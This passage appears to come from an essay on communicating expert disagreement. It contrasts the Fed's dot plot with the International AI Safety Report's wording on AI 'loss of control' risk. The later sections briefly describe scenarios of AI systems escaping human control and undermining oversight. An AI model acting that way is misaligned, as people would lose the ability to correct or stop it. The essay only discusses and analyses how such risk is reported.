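Investors often read the chart as the committee's plan. In March 2014, some dots moved up and investors took this as a sign that interest rates would rise sooner. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told reporters that the dot plot was not the committee's main way of communicating its policy. Each dot is one policymaker's view and depends on that person's own forecast of the economy. The chart doesn't show whether two policymakers chose different rates because they disagree about what inflation will do or because they agree about inflation but want to respond to it differently.

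When the dots are close together, a reader can also mistake the policymakers' agreement for certainty about the future. In December 2021, every policymaker's dot for the end of 2022 lay between about 0.4% and 1.1%, with a median of 0.9%. Inflation then rose far more than they expected, and by the end of 2022 the Fed had set its target range at 4.25–4.5%, roughly four times the highest dot.

A chart with one dot per AI researcher would carry the same danger, so it would need a plain statement that it shows how much researchers disagree, not how precisely anyone has measured the risk.

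### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest counterpart to the IPCC's assessments. More than 100 experts write it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and over 30 governments and international organisations back it. It considers "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

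In the first full edition, from January 2025, some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition also describes the disagreement in words and gives no probability of its own. It judges that current systems lack the abilities needed for such an outcome but are improving in relevant areas, and reports that experts differ widely on how likely it is in future.

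This approach is clearly better than an average at showing readers that there are both sceptical and worried experts. It also separates what they agree on, the limits of today's systems, from what they dispute. The report explains what loss of control would require, including systems both able and disposed to undermine human oversight. Those conditions resemble cruxes, although the report doesn't test which of them would change particular experts' minds.

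There are good reasons to leave out a probability. The authors could not have agreed on one, and any number in a report backed by so many governments would probably have been quoted as the official p(doom), without its conditions. As Oppenheimer and colleagues warned, an agreed range might also have excluded the possibilities that worried some authors most.

But readers interpret words such as "likely" very differently, as the experiments with IPCC terms showed. Readers also can't tell from the wording whether one in twenty experts or nearly half of them consider loss of control likely.
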